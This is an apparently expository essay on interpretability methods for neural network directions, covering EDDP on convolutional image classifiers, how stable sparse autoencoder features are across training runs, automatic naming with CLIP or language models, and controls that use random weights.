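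EDDP-U's scores can still depend on the target chosen for each loss, although the new scheme was meant to need less tuning because targets are easier to interpret than weights. On EfficientNet, changing the margin loss target from 5 to 4, which requires a wider margin, raised EDDP-U's S2 from 16.5 to 23.0. This was a larger gain than switching from perpendicular directions to EDDP-U gave on that network. On ResNet18, the same change made almost no difference. Doumanoglou and colleagues used the less favourable value for their main results, so they did not inflate their scores this way. But an engineer with unlabelled images could not have known which value was better.

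### Networks and layers without scores

The three papers by Doumanoglou and colleagues cover seven networks: AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3, ResNet18, ResNet50 and EfficientNet. All are convolutional networks trained on class labels. In each network, the researchers searched only the last layer with a spatial grid. They cite evidence that concepts are easier to separate with planes in later layers, so the method probably works best there. Scores for earlier layers, which tend to represent textures and simple shapes, might be lower or favour different concepts.

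Doumanoglou and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work. These networks divide an image into patches from the start and have replaced CNNs in many applications. In these papers, the researchers also don't test EDDP with more directions than dimensions, although nothing in the method rules this out, and they don't compare it with sparse autoencoders. EDDP's high S2 therefore doesn't show that sorting embeddings finds more human concepts than reconstructing them from a large dictionary.

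People contributed only indirectly, through annotations they had drawn for other purposes. An experiment like Zhang and colleagues', in which participants had to match highlighted regions to the right concept, could show whether the detectors with low IoUs are hard to understand or just highlight regions that differ from the outlines in Broden.

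## What can be said of a direction that has no name?

On ResNet18, 407 of the 512 directions that EDDP-C finds match a concept in Broden well enough to get a name. The other 105 fall below the IoU threshold of 0.04 for all 1,197 concepts. Some of these may respond to something real that nobody thought to list, and finding such things is a main reason to search without labels. Others may respond to a fragment of a listed concept, to a mixture of several, or to nothing consistent. An engineer can't distinguish these cases using the annotations, so she needs other evidence.

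### Three claims in one word

Researchers who call a direction interpretable may mean that the inputs that activate it look alike, that a person can name what those inputs share, or that the network uses the direction, so that its predictions change when an embedding moves along it. These properties often occur together, but any of them can hold without the others.

An eye doctor might see at once that twenty patches from retinal photographs show the same kind of mark, without having a word for it. A direction can also be easy to name but have no effect on the network's output. For example, a scene classifier might have a direction that responds to faces even though faces make no difference to any class. In ResNet18's last spatial layer, moving every embedding a distance t along a direction s changes the score of class k by t(s·w_k), where w_k is that class's vector. The layer has 512 dimensions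 and the network has only 365 classes, so at least 147 perpendicular directions have no effect on any score. Principal components, by contrast, can affect predictions but be hard to name. Doumanoglou and colleagues found that ResNet18's predictions were more sensitive to them than to EDDP-C's directions (0.74 against 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1), but PCA's detectors had a precision of only 0.25.

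An engineer needs only the network and its predictions to test whether the network uses a direction. Testing whether patches with high projections onto the direction look alike requires a measure of similarity from outside the layer, such as a second network or human judgments. These patches are close together along the direction by construction, so the layer's own distances would partly repeat the search's result.

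A name requires a vocabulary, which always comes from people, even if a model trained on their writing supplies it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a characteristic expressed as a description in natural language, and a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. By that definition, the mark on the retina isn't a concept until someone describes it.

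People can recognise what belongs to a direction without naming it. Participants in a study by Zhang and colleagues did this when they matched highlighted regions to example images. The test needs no annotated outlines, so it also works for directions that have no name.

### Finding a name afterwards

The simplest way to name a direction is to look at the patches with the highest projections onto it and write down what they share. This takes too long for hundreds or thousands of directions, so researchers have automated it.

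For images, an engineer can use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns both pictures and words into vectors, and a picture's vector lies close to those of words that describe it. She measures how similar each photograph is to each word on a list, then picks the word whose similarities correlate best with the detector's projections. Suppose the projections for four photographs are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0. Their similarities are 0.30, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.19 with "wheel", and 0.29, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20 with "car". The two words are nearly tied on the photograph with the highest projection, but over all four the correlation is above 0.99 for "wheel" and 0.73 for "car", so she picks "wheel".

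For text, Peng and colleagues describe a procedure that needs no word list. A language model reads passages with high and low values and proposes what the high ones have in common. A language model then marks which passages in another set contain the proposed concept, and the engineer compares these marks with the actual values.

This second step is a prediction test done by a machine instead of a person. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied a version of it to sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 directions. They tested each description on 100 passages that activated the direction and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, where guessing gives about 0.5. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. The typical description is therefore partly right about its direction but leaves many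 activations unexplained.

### How a name goes wrong

A name based on the top examples can be wrong for all the weaker ones. Quirke and colleagues found an entry that activated strongly on Python docstrings but faintly on many other kinds of text. You learn least from the top examples when a detector flags many patches, and EDDP's search on ResNet18 allows each detector to flag up to 50,000. An engineer can reduce the risk of a wrong name by drawing examples from the whole range above the threshold.

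A name can also be too broad and still get an excellent score. Suppose a detector responds only to German shepherds, and someone names it "dog". If 2 per cent of the photographs in the collection show a dog, a test with 100 active photographs and 100 random inactive ones contains about 102 dogs. Sorting the photographs by the word "dog" gives the right answer for about 198 of the 200. But if only one dog in twenty is a German shepherd, the name gives the wrong prediction for 95 per cent of the dogs in the collection. The test misses this because so few of the random photographs show other breeds. It needs inactive examples that resemble the active ones, like the matched sentences that Liu and Han's experts wrote to check their labels.

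A direction's name can be narrower than what the direction responds to. In a table of directions found in speeches from the US Congress, Peng and colleagues name one "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". The passages that activate it include a complaint that a bill contains no action, which fits the name. They also include the saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing, and the neutral remark that "one way to raise it would be to do something". The direction may respond to talk of doing something or nothing, whoever is supposed to do it, while the name describes a typical use of such phrases in Congress.

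Choosing a name from a fixed list causes a different problem, because some word on the list always fits best, even when none fits well. When Doumanoglou and colleagues broke down ResNet18's prediction for a photograph of a baseball field, the contributing directions included ones named "batter's box" and "baseball stadium", but also "martial arts gym", "indoor cavern" and "indoor ice rink". They suggest that when an irrelevant concept seems to influence a prediction, the direction's name may be misleading, and that a low IoU can be a sign of this. A model such as CLIP allows a longer list, but it learned from captions that people wrote, and those won't mention a mark that eye doctors have never described.

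Even a name that predicts activations well can refer to something that merely accompanies the real trigger, as when a "boat" detector responds to water. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) checks for this using pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one picture and striped in the other. The researchers first used annotations to find the directions that matched each attribute. A pair scores +1 if at least one direction matched to "striped belly" switches on when the stripes appear, −1 if all the matched directions switch off, and 0 if nothing changes. The average over many pairs measures how reliably the directions follow the attribute.

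In these tests, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to follow the edits less well, and dictionaries of moderate size gave the best compromise. This may be because a larger set of candidates contains more directions that happen to occur together with an attribute. An engineer without annotations could test a name that CLIP or a language model proposed in the same way, by editing only the named thing and checking whether the detector's output changes.

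### Counting detections and measuring likeness

Some measures can be computed without naming the directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues report *coverage*, the share of patches for which at least one detector returns yes, and *redundancy*, the average number of detectors that return yes for a patch. They also report *CLIP-based spread*, which measures how much the image regions found by each detector differ. For each detector, they take the 100 images with its most confident detections, crop a rectangle around the detected area, and compute the average distance between the CLIP vectors of the crops. They then average this distance over all detectors. A lower value means that the crops from each detector are more similar on average.

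The table gives the results for 512 directions on ResNet18. The third column of numbers is calculated from the redundancy r, the average number of detections per patch. If detectors fired rarely and independently, a share e⁻ʳ of the patches would have no detections.

| Directions | Coverage | Redundancy | Coverage if detectors were independent | CLIP-based spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDP-C | 86% | 1.28 | 72% | 6.73 |
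| Natural basis | 49% | 1.79 | 83% | 7.02 |
| Principal components | 77% | 10.05 | over 99.9% | 7.50 |

EDDP's detectors cover more patches than independent ones would, so they tend to respond to different patches. The natural units overlap more, leaving half of the patches without any detection and averaging 3.7 detections on each patch they cover. Principal components overlap even more, with 13 detections per covered patch.

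EDDP's losses are designed to produce high coverage and low redundancy, so achieving them shows only that the optimisation worked. For the other two methods, Doumanoglou and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, which largely determines the redundancy. PCA's 512 detectors each fire on 2 per cent of patches, so the average patch gets 512 × 0.02 ≈ 10.2 detections, whatever the directions are.

A meaningless set of detectors can also get perfect values for coverage and redundancy. If we assign each patch at random to one of 512 detectors, coverage is 100 per cent and redundancy is 1. K-means always produces these values too, however bad its clusters are. Lower redundancy isn't always better, since the detectors trained on labels gave more detections per patch than EDDP's and matched human concepts more closely.

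The CLIP-based spread is better evidence because the search never uses CLIP. EDDP-C's spread is about 10 per cent below that of the principal components and 4 per cent below that of the natural units. It's hard to say whether this is a large improvement without reference points, such as the spread of 100 random crops and of 100 crops that all show grass. The measure also covers only the top 100 images, so, like naming from top examples, it misses whatever else the direction responds to. Crop size may also affect the distances, since a detector that marks large areas produces crops of whole scenes and one that marks single patches produces close-ups.

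Directions with a lower spread don't always match the annotations better, either. In one comparison on ResNet18 with 448 directions, a search that kept the directions perpendicular had a spread of 6.44 and a precision of 0.71, while a search with free angles and no added losses had a spread of 6.57 and a precision of 0.88. On VGG16 with 384 directions, NMF and EDDP-U had almost the same precision (0.60 and 0.61) but different spreads (7.44 and 6.88). EDDP-U's detectors might have found consistent things that Broden doesn't list. CLIP might also be responding to the style or framing of the photographs. Doumanoglou and colleagues call CLIP a reliable proxy for human judgement of whether images belong together, but they tested no human participants, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

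### Does a second search find the same directions?

If a direction reflects something in the network, another search from a different random start should find it again. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Because the directions have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the reading directions and once on the writing directions, and counted a direction as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

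By this standard, only 42 per cent of the directions were shared. In the layer's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15, so the shared directions are not chance matches. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the directions in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. For a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, two runs that each learned 131,000 directions had 30 per cent of them in common.

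Many of the directions that didn't recur were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. On average, descriptions scored higher for directions that appeared in more runs. But even a direction that is easy to describe can be absent from the next run, so an engineer who does only one run will miss directions she could have recognised. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the network uses.

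The seriousness of this depends partly on the settings. In the same experiments, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more often than top-k ones, and agreement rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty, found that more than 90 per cent of directions were shared. But some apparent agreement may come from shared starting points. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed, which may explain why other researchers could match directions so well between its layers. UIBE has a similar weakness, because it always starts from the natural axes.

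Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders, each with 16,384 directions, on one layer of GPT-2. For each direction, they measured how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 per cent, but few directions were near it. Many recurred in nearly every autoencoder, and a smaller group in almost none.

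The unstable directions, which almost never recurred, mattered little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed directions from the code and measured how much worse the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions became. Removing unstable directions did less damage than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their firing less often. The unstable directions also tended to respond to superficial things. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable directions. GPT-5 could predict from the description alone whether a direction was stable, with 88 per cent accuracy.

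The unstable directions were reproducible as a group, though. In each run, they were concentrated in a region with fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable directions occupied, and this region closely matched across runs. The runs seem to have divided the same region in different ways.

For example, suppose that a network represents hue as an angle in a plane, as on a colour wheel. One search might find three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which a person would call red, green and blue. Another might find yellow, cyan and magenta, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can reconstruct any hue from at most two directions. The nearest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so by the standard of 0.7 no direction in one set matches any in the other. Both searches found the same plane, and all six names fit, but it would be wrong to claim that the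 network has a special direction for red.

Gerasimov and colleagues also mention Leask and colleagues (2025), who argued that the directions of a sparse autoencoder are not canonical units, because they change with the size of the dictionary and directions from different dictionaries can be merged. They also mention Fel and colleagues (2025), who reduced the instability by tying each direction to archetypes derived from the data. This constraint gives each run less freedom, so we would expect the runs to agree more, but their agreement doesn't show that the chosen directions are the network's own. In the colour example, all searches would agree if a rule made each one begin with red.

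### The same search in a network that has learned nothing

A search can also find the same understandable directions every time because of structure in the photographs or texts, regardless of what the network learned from them. One way to check for this is to repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) did this for language models and found that sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialised transformers can still produce directions with plausible automatic descriptions.

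A network with random weights can have directions that are easy to name, because it often gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Two patches of lawn have nearly the same colours and textures, so even random filters will usually place them close together and away from patches of sky. A search can then find a direction for grass, and its top patches will look alike. A trained network's grass direction may still be real, but a consistent set of patches with an obvious name is weak evidence that the network learned the concept, unless it does clearly better than the random one.

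Klotz and colleagues used a different control, keeping a trained vision network but replacing its trained autoencoder with one that had random weights. Of the measures they compared, only their own, which depend on human annotations, reliably gave trained autoencoders better scores than random ones. A measure that fails this check can't show that training the autoencoder achieved anything. Benson and colleagues' count of land-cover groups had the same flaw, since random directions did as well as learned ones.

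Even comparisons with annotations need an untrained control. A larger dictionary offers more candidates for each concept, so the best match improves with size even if every direction is random. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

The control with random network weights shows how much of a result comes from the inputs, and the control with random autoencoder weights shows how much comes from having many directions to choose from. EDDP's published comparisons use PCA, NMF and the natural units of the same trained networks, so they show which search works better in those networks. An engineer who wants to know what ResNet18 itself learned could run EDDP on an untrained copy and compare the precision and the CLIP-based spread between the two networks.

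### Are unlabelled directions best for finding unknown concepts?

A direction can be useful even if it is unstable or incomplete, if the task allows for that. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts a researcher couldn't have specified in advance than for acting on known concepts.

Peng and colleagues start from two large evaluations with disappointing results for autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues built 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained classifiers on either the embeddings of the language model Gemma 2 9B or an autoencoder's code. The code gave no advantage. Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including logistic regression, beat the autoencoder. Prompting or retraining a model also worked better than strengthening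 a direction for making it write about a chosen concept. In all of these tasks, someone had named the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's code loses some of the information in the embedding, so a classifier trained on the embedding for one specific task has an advantage.

Movva and colleagues wanted to know which features of a news headline predict how many readers engage with it. They trained an autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines, selected the directions that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one, using the descriptions as hypotheses. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, prompting and other methods did, and human raters found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, they found an active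 direction for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. They then confirmed this by intervening on the model.

Unreliable detectors can still be useful for discovery because researchers can check the resulting ideas without them. For example, a researcher who suspects that headlines about protests get more readers can label the headlines that mention protests and compare their readership with that of other headlines, even if the direction missed some of them. EDDP's detectors are precise but incomplete, so they suit this use. If a few patches make an engineer suspect a watermark, she can test the idea by adding and removing watermarks. If she needs to find every watermark, she can train a detector on labelled examples.

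The argument has limits that Peng and colleagues partly acknowledge. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, such as controlling how a model behaves. Newer methods also do better on those tasks, so the division between known and unknown concepts may not last. There is also less positive evidence than negative. Peng and colleagues describe only two successes in detail, one of them led by a co-author of the position paper, and both concern text. They made the division after the results were known, so new tasks would test it more fairly.

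They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer to her question. She may still understand it once she sees it, as with protests and watermarks. The final check depends on her understanding it, because she has to describe the concept before anyone can mark new examples of it. If a direction responds to something for which nobody has a word, a language model will give it either a poor name or a low score, and noise can produce the same result. Discarding every direction with a low score would remove the most novel findings along with the meaningless ones.

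A researcher can use examples to characterize a direction that has no name. She could show a person 20 patches that activate the direction, then ask them to sort 20 new patches by whether they also activate it, with each patch having an even chance of doing so. Someone who guesses would get at least 15 right only about 2 per cent of the time. Across EDDP's 105 unnamed directions on ResNet18, about two would still pass by luck, so she should retest those that pass with new patches. She should also test random directions, since Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random directions can share a theme. If people can sort the patches for an unnamed direction but not for the random ones, the unnamed direction responds to something they can see, and a specialist may be able to describe it.

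A failed test is harder to interpret. The direction may be noise, or it may represent a pattern that people don't notice but image classifiers can use, such as a fine texture. The person taking the test can't tell which, and neither can a naming model trained on human captions. If the direction reappears when the search starts from other random rotations, and removing it changes the network's predictions, a researcher has good reason to think that the network relies on something there, even though she can't yet say what it is.
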